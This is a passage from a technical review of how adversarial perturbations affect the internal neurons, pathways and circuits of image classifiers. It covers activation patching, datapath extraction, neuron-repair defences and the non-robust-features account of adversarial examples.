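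Neither ratio tests whether the activations are abnormal. The right comparison for that is the typical distance between two real images of the *target* class. If that distance is 10 units, an attacked image at 10.6 looks fairly ordinary, but if it is 7, the attacked image looks abnormal.

Another experiment by Dong and colleagues comes closer to this test. They fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the activations of each class and calculated how probable an image's activations were, given the class that the network predicted. They then used this probability to separate attacked images from clean ones. They measured the separation by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attacked image has less probable activations than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was 0.817 for AlexNet, 0.847 for VGG-16 and 0.926 for ResNet-18.

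Many attacked images therefore fit their new class poorly, although in AlexNet they overlapped heavily with clean images. The choice of targets probably widened the gap between attacked and clean images, because the attack had to push every image into one of the classes that suited it least.

### Does training restore the meaning?

The adversarial training in the table added a penalty on the distance between the activations of a clean image and those of its attacked version, again in the last convolutional layer. After this training, the neurons' themes reappeared in the attacked images. The content score stayed high even for very specific neurons, and the label score stayed low.

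Dong and colleagues made this comparison on the same 500,000 images, which they had designed to fool the networks before retraining. The retrained networks classified 41% to 46% of these images correctly, compared with 50% to 64% of the clean photographs, so the old attack had become much less effective. A new single-step attack with a perturbation limit of 5 out of 255 still cut their accuracy to between 4% and 10%. The neurons may have kept their meaning mainly because the old images no longer worked as attacks. Repeating the comparison on images that fool the retrained networks would show whether this is the reason.

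In one of the paper's examples, the retrained VGG-16 classified an attacked photograph of a bulbul, a songbird, as a moving van, even though one of the neurons with the most influence on this prediction was a neuron for birds. This fits the hypothesis that Dong and colleagues had rejected for ordinary networks, in which the network's internal representations still match the picture but the classification is wrong.

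Something similar can happen in ordinary networks. In *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes*, Gulshad, Akata and colleagues (2019) learned a linear map from the features of a ResNet-152 classifier to describable attributes such as "blue head" or "white belly". They could then also classify an image by choosing the class whose known attributes best matched the predicted ones. They attacked only the ordinary classifier.

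In their leading example, the predicted class changed from painted bunting to herring gull, and the predicted attributes changed from a red belly and a blue head to a white belly and a white head. The features now matched the wrong class, as Dong and colleagues would expect.

The accuracy figures are more mixed. On a collection of 200 bird species, the weakest attack cut the ordinary classifier's accuracy from 81% to 31%, while the attribute-based classifier fell only about 20 points from 77%. For many of the birds that the network misclassified, its features still held enough information to identify the right species. Gulshad and colleagues suggest that this is because related species share many attributes, so an attack has to alter a lot of them to change the best match. On a collection of 50 easily distinguished animals, both classifiers lost about 20 points, so how far the network's features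 shift toward the wrong label depends on the classes involved.

### Raising one class and lowering another

To change a label, an attack can lower the logit of the true class, raise that of another class, or do both. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, measured the balance for different parts of the image. They divided each attacked image into squares of 13 by 13 pixels, removed the perturbation from one square at a time, and recorded two numbers: how far the true class's logit recovered (d_true) and how far the target's logit fell (d_target). The promotion-suppression ratio of the square is

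r = log₂(d_target / d_true)

If removing the perturbation from one square raises the true logit by 0.2 and lowers the target logit by 0.8, then r = log₂ 4 = 2. Xu and colleagues call a square promotion-dominated if r is above 1, meaning its perturbation raises the target logit more than twice as much as it lowers the true logit. If r is below −1, the square is suppression-dominated, and squares in between do both. A small positive minimum for d_true and d_target keeps the ratio defined when a square has no effect or works against the attack.

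In an image of a badger that the attack made the network classify as a computer, most squares mainly promoted "computer". The researchers compared such patterns with heatmaps of the regions that count most towards each class. The attack tended to suppress the true class in the regions that mattered for that class, and to promote the target class in the regions that mattered for the target.

They also tried confining the perturbation to the regions that mattered for the true class. For an image of a flatworm attacked to look like a knot, this required more distortion, and the largest amount in any square rose from 0.25 to 1.2.

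Many of the changes in a typical perturbation turned out to be unnecessary. Across 5,000 images, the Carlini–Wagner attack on a ResNet changed about 268,000 input values per image, nearly all of them. When Xu and colleagues restricted the attack to the influential squares, it changed about 21,000 values per image and still succeeded every time, with a perturbation of almost the same overall length.

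### Which units lose a concept and which gain one

The ratio describes parts of the image, so Xu and colleagues turned to network dissection, a technique that David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, to study the units inside. (A unit here is a channel.) Network dissection uses a collection of images in which people have labelled the pixels with colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For each unit, it marks the image positions where the activation is in the unit's own top 5%, and then calculates the overlap with the pixels labelled with a concept:

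overlap = area that the unit and the concept share ÷ area that either of them covers

If a unit's marked region and a lamp each cover 100 pixels and share 50, their overlap is 50/150, or 0.33. To score a unit over the whole image collection, researchers add up the shared areas and the combined areas, then divide the first total by the second. A unit usually counts as a concept detector if its score is above just 0.04, so a unit labeled a lamp detector can still respond mostly to other things.

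Xu and colleagues attacked the labelled images with PGD and measured how much the marked region of each unit in ResNet-152 changed. They compared the most sensitive units in a layer with units drawn at random. The sensitive units overlapped more with human concepts, in most cases by more than chance would explain (p < 0.05). The link between sensitivity and overlap was stronger in the deep layers. The test shows that this link exists but does not show that it is strong. The researchers also did not compare the attack with random noise, which might disturb the same units.

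In one of their examples, a picture of a table lamp was attacked to look like a studio couch, and the last layers lost their response to "lamp" and gained one to "sofa". In another, a picture of an airliner was attacked to look like a seashore, and the response to "airplane" faded while one to "beach" appeared. In the early layers, the response to "orange" weakened in the lamp picture, but the response to "blue" survived in the airliner picture, perhaps because blue is as typical of the sea as of the sky and the attack did not change features the two classes share.

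If a few such units matter most, disabling them should weaken the attack. Xu and colleagues switched off the ten most sensitive concept-matching units in the last convolutional layer and compared the result with switching off ten random units. They tested 1,000 images against PGD with increasing numbers of steps.

| | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 50 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
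| Ten sensitive units off | 75.9% | 60.1% | 39.7% | 33.6% |
| Ten random units off | 77.0% | 40.5% | 18.3% | 14.3% |
| Nothing off | 78.2% | 41.7% | 18.8% | 15.7% |

Intervening on ten of the 2,048 units more than doubled accuracy under the longest attack and lowered accuracy on clean images by about two points. This result is clearer than that of the damping experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which weakening a tenth of the neurons soon ruined accuracy on ordinary images too.

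Still, accuracy fell with every increase in steps, so a longer attack would probably lower it further. The gain would also mean less if PGD had calculated its steps on the unmasked network, because the perturbation would then have been optimized for a different network from the one it had to fool. Xu and colleagues call the result preliminary.

### Finding a route through the network

Single units do not show where in the network the prediction turns. For that, Cao and colleagues extract a datapath. For an image x, they look for the set of neurons S that minimises

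(p(x) − p(x; S))² + λ · |S|

Here p(x) is the full network's prediction, p(x; S) is the prediction when only the neurons in S contribute, |S| is the number of neurons in S, and λ is the penalty for each extra neuron. The first term helps preserve the prediction, and the penalty keeps the set small. A network with millions of neurons has too many possible sets to try them all, so the researchers select whole channels. They multiply each channel's output by a gate between 0 and 1 and adjust the gates by gradient descent.

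To show how arbitrary the choice can be, Cao and colleagues trained a six-layer network on CIFAR-10 and found two datapaths that satisfied the formula almost equally well for the same picture of a deer. Each path included a different channel that responded to the deer's head.

Such interchangeable channels can create false differences between images. To limit these differences, the researchers extract the paths one after another, for example starting with the attacked image, and penalise each new path for differing from the earlier ones. The penalty also makes the paths look more alike than if they were extracted independently.

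### How a panda became a monkey

Cao and colleagues built these paths into AEVis, a visual tool for comparing them. In one case study, a member of the team that won the 2017 NIPS competition on adversarial attacks examined a photograph of a panda that ResNet-101, a 101-layer network, classified as a guenon monkey after an attack.

The datapaths of the clean and the attacked panda began to separate at one layer, and the gap became large some layers later. At that later layer, the expert picked the channel whose activation differed most between the two images, which normally responded to round black patches such as a panda's ear or eye. The neurons over the ear fired for the clean photograph but not for the attacked one.

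He then looked for the earlier channels that contributed most to this difference. He traced it back to the layer where the paths began to separate, and to a channel that responded to boundaries between black and white. This channel detected the outline of the ear in the clean photograph but not in the attacked one. He arrived at the same channel when he started from two other late layers, and concluded that the missed outline was the root cause of the failure to recognise a panda.

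The loss of the ear does not explain why the network predicted a monkey. Near the output, the attacked panda's path merged with that of a real guenon. The channel that contributed most to the wrong prediction normally responded to monkeys, but here it responded to the top right corner of the picture, where there was no monkey.

Tracing backwards again, the expert found a channel for monkey faces that responded to a dark strip with a lighter patch on either side, like a nose between two cheeks. The strip was also in the clean photograph, but the channel had not responded to it there. The difference seemed to come from an earlier channel for animal eyes, which fired at a small spot in the attacked image. Together, the "eye" and the "nose" had roughly the layout of a face.

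The account is detailed and plausible, but its method would produce an explanation for almost any image, because at every layer some channel must show the largest difference and some earlier channel must contribute most to it. The expert also interpreted each channel by looking at pictures that excite it, and he could have read too much into evidence as slight as a dark strip in a corner. A claim about a root cause also requires restoring the boundary channel's clean activation to see whether the ear detector recovers and the label returns to "panda", and he did not do this.

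The choice of images adds to the doubt. The expert selected the panda and one other picture from a set of 1,000, preferring images that an automatic score rated as neither clearly attacked nor clearly clean. The guenon used for comparison was the one, out of ten, whose datapath most resembled the attacked panda's, which made the merging look about as strong as it could.

His other picture showed a cannon, which the network classified as a racket. The channel for the cannon's wheel stopped firing, and channels for a racket's net and throat responded to streaks on the ground and the gun mount. This explanation is similar to the one for the panda and has the same weaknesses.

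In an earlier version of the study, published under the same title, Mengchen Liu, Shixia Liu and colleagues (2018) also tested the attacked panda on VGG-16, which labelled it a beagle, apparently because a channel for black noses responded to the panda's black ear. They found no clear layer where the panda's path merged with that of real beagles. The network gave the panda a 0.46 probability of being a beagle, compared with at least 0.75 for the real dogs, and the researchers suggest that the paths never fully merged.

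### How common is the pattern?

Cao and colleagues also used images from 100 classes to count how often a path first diverges and then merges. For each misclassified image, they extracted the paths of 20 real images of the wrong class. At each layer of ResNet-101, they measured the distance from the attacked image's path to its clean twin's path and subtracted the distance from the attacked image's path to the real wrong-class image's path. They counted the pattern as present if this difference grew at each of the last eight layers and was largest at the end.

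When they compared each attacked image with the real image whose path was most similar, they found the pattern in 4.2% of cases. With the five most similar images, they found it an average of 0.209 times per attacked image, again about 4% of comparisons. The figure for pandas was 6.1%, and no class in a separate set of ten exceeded 8%.

The criterion is strict, since a single dip in eight layers fails it. If the difference rose or fell at random, eight rises in a row would happen only about 0.4% of the time, so the pattern is probably real. But the smooth separation and merging in the panda's case are far from typical, at least by this measure. An extraction method without the penalty for differing paths lowered the average to 1.1%, so the result depends heavily on how the researchers choose the path.

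### Critical paths and effective paths

That other method came from Wang, Su and colleagues, in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths* (2018). They also put a gate on every channel and searched for the fewest open gates that preserved the prediction, but they found each image's path separately. In VGG-16, an average path used 13.5% of the channels. When they instead removed channels in order of activation size and stopped just before the prediction changed, 89% of the channels remained.

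The network's accuracy depends on the selected channels. When Wang and colleagues switched off the most critical 1% of the channels on each path, which was 0.13% of all channels, accuracy fell by about 34 percentage points. However, their gates can take values up to 10, so they can amplify a channel as well as block it. A path may therefore preserve the prediction only because the procedure has amplified some of its channels.

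The researchers compared paths by correlating the gate values of two images, layer by layer. When an attack made the network classify a tabby cat as a car wheel, the image's path was much like that of the clean image in the low layers, moved away from it in the middle layers, and resembled the paths of real car wheels in the high layers. When the attack changed the classification to tiger cat instead, they could hardly see any divergence, because tabby cats and tiger cats use much the same channels.

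*Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction* (Qiu, Leng and colleagues, 2019) extracts an "effective path" without searching for gates. The method starts at the output neuron of the predicted class and works backwards. At each neuron, it ranks the incoming contributions (activation times weight) and keeps the fewest that add up to at least half of the neuron's total. If four inputs contribute 4, 3, 2 and 1, it keeps the first two, since 4 alone is less than half of 10. It then repeats this for each neuron it has kept, back to the first layer.

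This takes about 1.4 seconds per image for AlexNet, compared with 106 seconds for the method of Wang and colleagues. Because each connection is either in a path or not, the researchers can also merge the paths of many images. The merged path for all the training images used 17.2% of the connections in VGG-16 and 20.5% in AlexNet. These shares are not comparable with the 13.5% from Wang and colleagues, which counts channels for one image. In LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, the paths of two classes shared about half of their combined connections. The share was 60% for the digits 5 and 8, and averaged about 35% for the digit 1 against the others.

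Qiu and colleagues used these class paths to measure how much of an image's path lies within the path of the class that the network predicts. The overlap was almost always complete for clean digits but usually incomplete for attacked ones. In AlexNet, six kinds of attack produced nearly the same profile of overlap across the layers, with the largest loss in the middle of the network, where the convolutional layers end and the fully connected ones begin.

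An attacked image reaches the wrong label partly through connections that training images of that class did not use. This abnormality can be measured without the clean image or the right answer, because the comparison is with the predicted class. Wang and colleagues stress that attacked images follow the typical route of the target class in the high layers. The two findings are compatible, because an attacked image's route can resemble the typical route for car wheels and still match it less closely than a real car wheel's route would.

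Qiu and colleagues applied a simple linear rule to the overlaps to separate attacked from clean images. The AUC was 0.92 to 0.95 on LeNet, mostly 0.85 to 0.86 on AlexNet and 0.88 to 0.89 on ResNet-50 for attacks that did not aim at a particular class. Wang and colleagues had reported 0.88 to 0.92 on VGG-16, but only for attacks with a chosen target, because they expected other attacks to end in a similar class and change the path too little. Both sets of scores are too low for every attacked image to have had an unusual path. The effective-path method also flagged 94% of randomly generated images on LeNet, so an unusual path is a sign of unfamiliar input, not specifically of an attack.

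All of these methods select neurons for their role in the final prediction, so a merger with the target class is almost guaranteed near the output. This makes the lower and middle layers more informative.

### Does the answer depend on how small the path is?

Every extraction method has a setting that controls how much of the network it keeps. For effective paths, this is the share of each neuron's total that the kept inputs must supply. Qiu and colleagues varied this share on AlexNet and found that lowering it from 100% to 30% made the paths about ten times smaller. The paths separated attacked from clean images about equally well at shares from 100% down to 50%, and only slightly less well at 30%. The size of a path therefore means little by itself, but the main result is fairly robust to the choice of share.

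Researchers now often call such a path a circuit and select connections between larger components of a network. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) extracts a circuit for each class in a vision transformer. It also identifies circuits behind typographic attacks on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In these attacks, a written word placed in the picture misleads the model. The researchers also used circuits to steer models away from harmful behaviour, whereas the expert in the AEVis case studies only observed the paths.

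Which of two models has the smaller circuit can depend on the threshold, meaning how much of the full model's behaviour the circuit must reproduce. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares an ordinary model with an adversarially trained one. At a threshold of 70%, the ordinary model had the smaller circuit. At 85%, both needed 1,000 connections, and at 90% and 95% the adversarially trained model's circuit was much smaller. A study using only one of these thresholds could have reported any of the three results. The layers where the panda's paths separate and merge were also found with a single value of λ, and have not been checked at others.

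## Do the changed neurons cause the error?

A neuron's activation can change a lot during an error without contributing to it. Suppose an attack raises the activation of a neuron that has equal weights to the true class and the wrong class. The increase shifts both logits by the same amount, whatever its size, so the gap between them stays the same. A neuron that pushes the network towards the wrong answer could show the same increase, so measuring the change alone isn't enough to distinguish the two.

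Xu and colleagues switched off sensitive units, and Zhang and colleagues damped them. Both came closer to a causal test, but a cleaner experiment changes only what the attack changed.

### Three tests of cause

If a small group of neurons causes an error, three things should be true:

- Restoration: if the attacked image runs through the network but these neurons get their clean activations back, the correct answer returns.
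- Imposition: if the clean image runs through the network but these neurons get their attacked activations, the answer breaks.
- Control: equally large changes to other neurons do neither.

Restoration and imposition can give different results, even in a tiny network. Usman, Gopinath and colleagues (2021), in *NNrepair*, describe one with two inputs and two classes. Its last hidden layer has two neurons, here called A and B, which determine the scores:

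class 0 = −1.5A + 2B

class 1 = 2.5A + 1.5B

The network correctly classifies the input (0, 1) as class 1. Changing the input to (0.6, 1) makes the network classify it as class 0. The last two rows of the table mix activations from the two runs, and their scores are calculated using the weights.

| | A | B | Class 0 | Class 1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.85 | 8.25 | 1 |
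| Attacked | 0.33 | 3.2 | 5.91 | 5.63 | 0 |
| A clean, B attacked | 2.1 | 3.2 | 3.25 | 10.05 | 1 |
| A attacked, B clean | 0.33 | 2.0 | 3.51 | 3.83 | 1 |

Restoring either neuron corrects the answer, but setting only one neuron to its attacked value in the clean run does not cause the error. The error occurs only when both neurons change. A researcher who ran only the restoration test could attribute the whole error to A or B, depending on which they restored first.

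Restoring other neurons that the attack changed by a similar amount is a fairer control than changing other neurons at random. Networks tolerate random noise well, so random changes will usually have no effect, and almost any neurons suspected of causing the error will seem important by comparison.

### Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching is the usual way to run the restoration test. It works as follows:

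1. Run the network on the clean image and store every activation.
2. Run it on the attacked image and record the logits.
3. Run it on the attacked image again, but replace one neuron's activation with the stored clean value. Let the layers above continue from there.
4. Repeat the third step for every neuron of interest.

Researchers usually score the result by the logit gap, which is the true class's logit minus the wrong class's logit:

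patch effect = (gap after patching − gap under attack) ÷ (clean gap − gap under attack)

A patch effect of 0 means patching changed nothing, and 1 means it restored the whole gap. In the small network, the gap is 7.40 for the clean input and −0.28 under attack. Restoring A brings it to 6.80, a patch effect of 0.92. Restoring B brings it to only 0.32, a patch effect of 0.08, but this still repairs the answer because the attack had barely succeeded. If an attack turns a gap of 10 into −10, the patch effect must be above 0.5 for the true class to overtake the wrong one.

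The two patch effects add up to 1 because the logits are weighted sums of the activations in the last hidden layer. For any network and any successful attack, the patch effects of all the neurons in that layer add up to 1, so restoring the whole layer always repairs the answer.

The useful measure is how few neurons must be restored to repair the answer. If 1,000 neurons shared the effect equally, each would have a patch effect of 0.001. How early these neurons are in the network also matters, because a neuron just below the logits may only pass on a disturbance that began in a much earlier layer. Restoring that neuron would repair the answer even if it had responded normally to its inputs.

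### Patching GoogLeNet

Rathi and Yu applied the method to GoogLeNet in *What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?*, a 2024 student project for a Stanford University course. They used PGD to push each of 256 ImageNet photographs towards a randomly chosen wrong class, which cut the network's accuracy on them from 74.22% to zero. They then patched every convolutional channel in turn.

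For one image, the average patch effect was 0.002, but a single channel in the network's last block had an effect of 0.208. The other images were similar, and on average the most influential channel had a patch effect about 0.2 above the mean. Rathi and Yu also found that this largest effect was significantly above zero, but that is less informative than the comparison with the average channel, because the largest of several thousand values would probably be above zero anyway.

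These influential channels mostly differed from image to image, with 184 different ones across the 256 images. The number dropped to 54 when Rathi and Yu attacked a single photograph towards 256 different classes, and to 87 when they attacked 256 photographs towards a single class. The original picture therefore seems to matter more than the target. This would make sense if patching often works by restoring a channel that supports the true class, since restoring that channel could then help against any target class.

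Nearly all the influential channels were late in the network. Of the 256, 254 were in the 32nd convolutional layer or later, and 161 were in the last 15 layers. Rathi and Yu conclude that GoogLeNet processes clean and attacked images similarly in its early layers. But patching single channels would give the same result if the attack disturbed many early channels slightly, because restoring one would leave the others disturbed. Restoring increasing numbers of channels together in an early layer would help distinguish these two explanations.

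Rathi and Yu also looked for circuits, meaning small groups of connected channels, with an automatic method that removes any channel with a patch effect below 0.1. Most of the remaining circuits had two or three channels, and the largest had 11. In one example, an attack had changed the network's label from "wooden spoon" to "ox" with 99.94% confidence, and patching a circuit restored "wooden spoon" with 99.83% confidence.

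That example can't be typical, because patching a circuit had an average effect of only 0.261. With about three quarters of the gap remaining, a confidently misclassified image would still be misclassified. Rathi and Yu do not report how often patching restored the correct label. They also did not impose activations from attacked images on clean ones or compare channels that had changed by similar amounts, so the study covers only part of the restoration test.

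In a final experiment, the researchers changed the attacked image itself until the most influential channel returned to roughly its clean activation. GoogLeNet then classified 21.86% of the images correctly. Only 7.03% kept the label from the attack, so about 70% received a label that matched neither the clean run nor the attacked one. Changing the pixels also alters many other channels, and any new perturbation might disrupt a finely tuned attack. Repeating the procedure with a randomly chosen channel would show how much of the recovery depends on the influential one.

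### Repairing the neurons blamed for an error

Patching needs the clean version of every attacked image, so it can't serve as a defence. Repair methods change the network's weights at the suspect neurons, and the correction applies to every input. But a successful repair is weaker evidence than successful patching that those neurons caused the error, because changing the weights just before the logits can correct an answer wherever the disturbance began.

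NNrepair illustrates this problem. For each class, it learns which neurons in a late layer are usually on (above zero) and which are usually off when the network answers correctly. If a misclassified input breaks this activation pattern, the method marks the neurons that differ as faulty. A constraint solver, which searches for values that satisfy a list of conditions, then looks for small weight changes that restore the pattern and preserve it on inputs the network already classifies correctly.

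In the two-neuron example, A and B are both on for the attacked input, as they are for the clean input, so the attack doesn't break the pattern. Usman and colleagues conclude that repair inside the network would not work here. Instead, they increase the last-layer weight connecting B to class 1 from 1.5 to 1.6. This raises the score for class 1 from 5.63 to 5.95, just above the 5.91 for class 0.

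The hidden layer was still disturbed. A's activation had fallen from 2.1 to 0.33, and restoring it would have corrected the answer by a wide margin. The on/off pattern doesn't show this drop because it leaves out the size of activations. The example therefore shows a limit of the method and leaves open where the fault was.

On a handwritten-digit classifier attacked with the fast gradient sign method, repairing the last layer raised accuracy on attacked images from 28.37% to 38.77% but lowered accuracy on clean ones by 3.14 percentage points. Repairing the layer below raised accuracy on attacked images by only 3.87 points and lowered it on clean ones by 4.15. On CIFAR-10, the best gain was 0.34 points.

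AI-Lancet (2021) is a repair method designed mainly for backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker plants during training, so that a trigger such as a white square in the corner makes the network give a chosen answer. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes how AI-Lancet compares the features of a suspect input with those of a copy that lacks the suspicious area, and narrows down the neurons responsible by progressively disabling them. It repairs the network by reversing the sign of the values at those neurons. The method does less well against adversarial perturbations, possibly in part because they usually cover the whole image and leave no obvious area to remove.

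Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared AI-Lancet with their own method, SHARPEN, in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*. SHARPEN uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a result among players by averaging what each adds to every possible group of the others. Calculating them exactly is impractical for a large network, so SHARPEN approximates them. It looks for the layers whose contributions differ most between faulty and normal behaviour, and then, within those layers, for the neurons whose contributions differ most.

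An evolutionary search then adjusts the weights of these neurons. It tries many random changes, keeps the better ones and uses them to guide the next round. The search favours changes that reduce the attack's success, preserve accuracy on clean images and keep activations close to normal.

The researchers also tested CARE, a method that *Causality-based Neural Network Repair* (2022) introduced and applied to backdoors, unfairness and safety violations. The table gives the relative reductions in attack success and clean accuracy for a VGG-13 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 trained on traffic signs.

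| | VGG-13: attack success | VGG-13: clean accuracy | ResNet-18: attack success | ResNet-18: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Lancet | −59.50% | −1.26% | −27.90% | −1.92% |
| CARE | −90.10% | −2.05% | −96.20% | −2.04% |
| SHARPEN | −95.00% | −0.66% | −99.80% | −0.37% |

SHARPEN reduced attack success on VGG-13 from 80% to about 4%. But Sun and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the network gives the chosen wrong label, which was "airplane" for CIFAR-10. A picture of a ship whose label changed from "airplane" to "truck" would therefore count as repaired.

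SHARPEN also tested its repaired networks on attacks made before the repair. Dong and colleagues' retrained networks did much better on adversarial images made before the retraining than on new ones, so SHARPEN's results may also overstate how well the repair works. The results show that the repair works on unseen images from the same attack, but not that it would stop an attacker who knows the new weights.

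As a control, the researchers applied the same kind of search to randomly chosen neurons in VGG-13, and attack success fell by only 0.48%. It fell by 0.66% when they used the neurons that SHARPEN ranked as least suspicious. The choice of neurons therefore matters a great deal for the repair.

It is less clear whether the selected neurons were faulty or just had more influence on the output. Shapley values measure contribution to the output, so changing neurons with high values tends to change the answer, whatever caused the error. A stricter control would choose neurons with equal influence that the attack had hardly changed.

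Researchers can test whether a localisation method finds the faulty neurons by planting a backdoor and recording which neurons it affects. *BDefects4NN* (2024) tested six methods this way, and they averaged only 17.64% on its measure of effectiveness. Adversarial examples come with no such record of faulty neurons, so a repair method could succeed for reasons unrelated to the neurons it identified.

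### Damping suspect channels

Other defences leave the trained weights unchanged and adjust the activations as the network runs. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) first compared the channels in the last hidden layer for clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images. In ordinary networks, attacked images produced larger activations and used the channels more evenly. They often activated channels that clean images of the same class rarely used, and inhibited some that clean images used often. Adversarial training largely removed the difference in activation size, but some of the rarely used channels still responded to attacks.

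Their defence, known as CAS, adds a small classifier to a hidden layer. This classifier has a weight for every combination of channel and class, and the network multiplies each channel by its weight for one class:

new activation = old activation × channel's weight for the class

During training, CAS uses the true class. At test time, that class is unknown, so CAS uses the class that the small classifier predicts. It then weakens the channels that matter little for the class it used, before they reach the next layer.

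When Bai and colleagues added CAS to an adversarially trained ResNet-18, accuracy rose from 46.50% to 48.88% under a 20-step PGD attack and from 84.27% to 86.79% on clean images. Adding the small classifier without the suppression step gave only 44.20% accuracy under attack, so the suppression itself seemed to help.

CAS depends on a prediction that an attacker can also target. If an attack makes the small classifier predict "truck" for a picture of a cat, CAS will weaken the channels that could have corrected the mistake. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested this in *CIFS* with attacks that targeted the final output and the small classifiers in different proportions.

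The proportion made a large difference. When a 100-step PGD attack targeted only the final output, accuracy was 88.24%, slightly higher than the 86.73% on clean images, which suggests that the attack was following misleading gradients. When it targeted only one of the added classifiers, accuracy fell to 43.22%. A network with the same adversarial training but no CAS scored 44.72%. CAS also did slightly worse under a reduced version of AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with 42.70% against 44.00%.

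Bai and colleagues had also attacked the small classifier on its own, and the network with CAS still did slightly better than the one without. The two studies differ in that Yan and colleagues placed CAS in two layers, while Bai and colleagues mostly used one. But the small gain in the original study disappeared when the attacker could choose among several targets.

Yan and colleagues proposed a replacement, CIFS, which chooses channels using the two most likely classes instead of one, so the true class is more likely to be included. At the end of training, CIFS raised ResNet-18's accuracy under 100-step PGD from 44.72% to 48.70%.

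CIFS produces most of that gain by reducing overfitting late in training. When Yan and colleagues compared each network at its most robust point in training, the scores were 49.76% with CIFS and 49.47% without it. In a larger network, the score was lower with CIFS (52.03%) than without it (54.17%). Stopping adversarial training at the right time therefore worked about as well as selecting channels.

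### Is the fault local or spread out?

For a single image, the error appears to come partly from a few channels, at least near the output. In GoogLeNet, one channel among thousands often accounted for about a fifth of the change in the logit gap. Adding a few more channels raised this only to about a quarter, so most of the effect was outside these channels.

Across images, the fault is much more spread out. In the GoogLeNet experiment, the influential channels changed with the picture and the target. If the same few neurons caused most errors, they should have turned up repeatedly, and permanently damping them should have protected the network against new attacks as well as old ones. The protection that Xu and colleagues gained by switching off ten units also shrank as the attack took more steps. Attackers can apparently find other ways to fool the network when one is blocked.

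This conclusion is tentative because the direct evidence comes from one small study of one network. That evidence also mostly concerns late layers, where a few neurons can have a large effect on the network's answer even if they are only responding normally to a disturbance from earlier layers.

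## Is the activity abnormal, or normal use of patterns people cannot see?

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that photographs contain faint patterns that predict the class but that people do not notice. Networks learn to use these patterns because training favours any pattern that improves accuracy. On this account, an attack replaces the faint patterns of the true class with those of another class, and the network responds to them as it would in any other photograph. A neuron that usually fires for birds could therefore be working normally when it fires for an altered picture of a truck, because the picture now contains patterns typical of birds.

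### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over natural images. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0

E stands for the average over natural images. A feature is robustly useful if it still predicts the label after the most harmful allowed change δ to each image:

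E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, with γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but the average in the second is below zero, so an attack can make the feature point to the wrong class.

Suppose every cat picture contains a faint checkerboard that changes each pixel by 1/255, and every dog picture contains the reverse pattern. After scaling, this feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, so it predicts the class perfectly. An attack that can change each pixel by up to 8/255 can shift this feature by 8, which takes a cat from +1 to −7. Now suppose cat pictures are also brighter than mid-grey by 100/255, and dog pictures are darker by the same amount. The same attack can only lower a cat's brightness feature from 1 to 0.92.

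The checkerboard and the brightness predict the label equally well, so ordinary training does not distinguish between them. Adversarial training does, because an attacker can reverse the checkerboard and make it misleading.

### Training on images with the wrong labels

To test whether real photographs contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on pictures whose labels looked wrong:

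1. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on the original images.
2. For each training image, they chose a target class and ran 100 steps of PGD to make the network predict it.
3. They gave the altered image the label of the target class.
4. They trained a new network from scratch on the altered images alone, then tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

On CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the perturbation had a length of at most 0.5, or about 2/255 per value if spread evenly. The researchers also used Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird and insect. They drew the target class at random in one version of the experiment and always used the next class on the list in the other, so that cats became "deer" and deer became "dog".

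| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, next-class labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The next-class result is more striking because every cat in the training set was labeled "deer". A network that learned from the visible content would therefore classify real cats as deer and score close to zero. The new network instead classified 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly and gave the next-class label to only 16.2%. It could only have learned the correct association from the perturbations. On CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected later, accuracy was 55% with random labels and 44% with next-class labels, so the result does not depend on one set of test images.

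As a control, the researchers built the altered images with an adversarially trained network. An attack of this size seldom changes such a network's prediction, so the perturbations should contain few patterns that predict the target class, while the visible content stays in place. With next-class labels, accuracy on the correct labels fell to 5.8%, and the new network gave 65.5% of the test images the next-class label, such as "deer" for a cat. With random labels, accuracy was 25.2%.

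They also tried to remove the non-robust features from the training set. They altered a randomly chosen image until its activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network matched those of a second image, then gave it the second image's label. Ordinary training on these images gave 85.4% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 21.9% under attack with a budget of 0.5. Under the same attack, ordinary training on the original images gave 0%, and adversarial training gave 70.9%.

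This second experiment has replicated less well. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated it in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) with a max-norm budget of 8/255. The new network's accuracy under attack was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. Most successful attacks on the new network appeared to use non-robust features, which had apparently survived the filtering or returned during training. The main result still holds, however, because their repeat of the relabelled training gave 62.0% and 33.4%.

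### Why a pure malfunction does not fit

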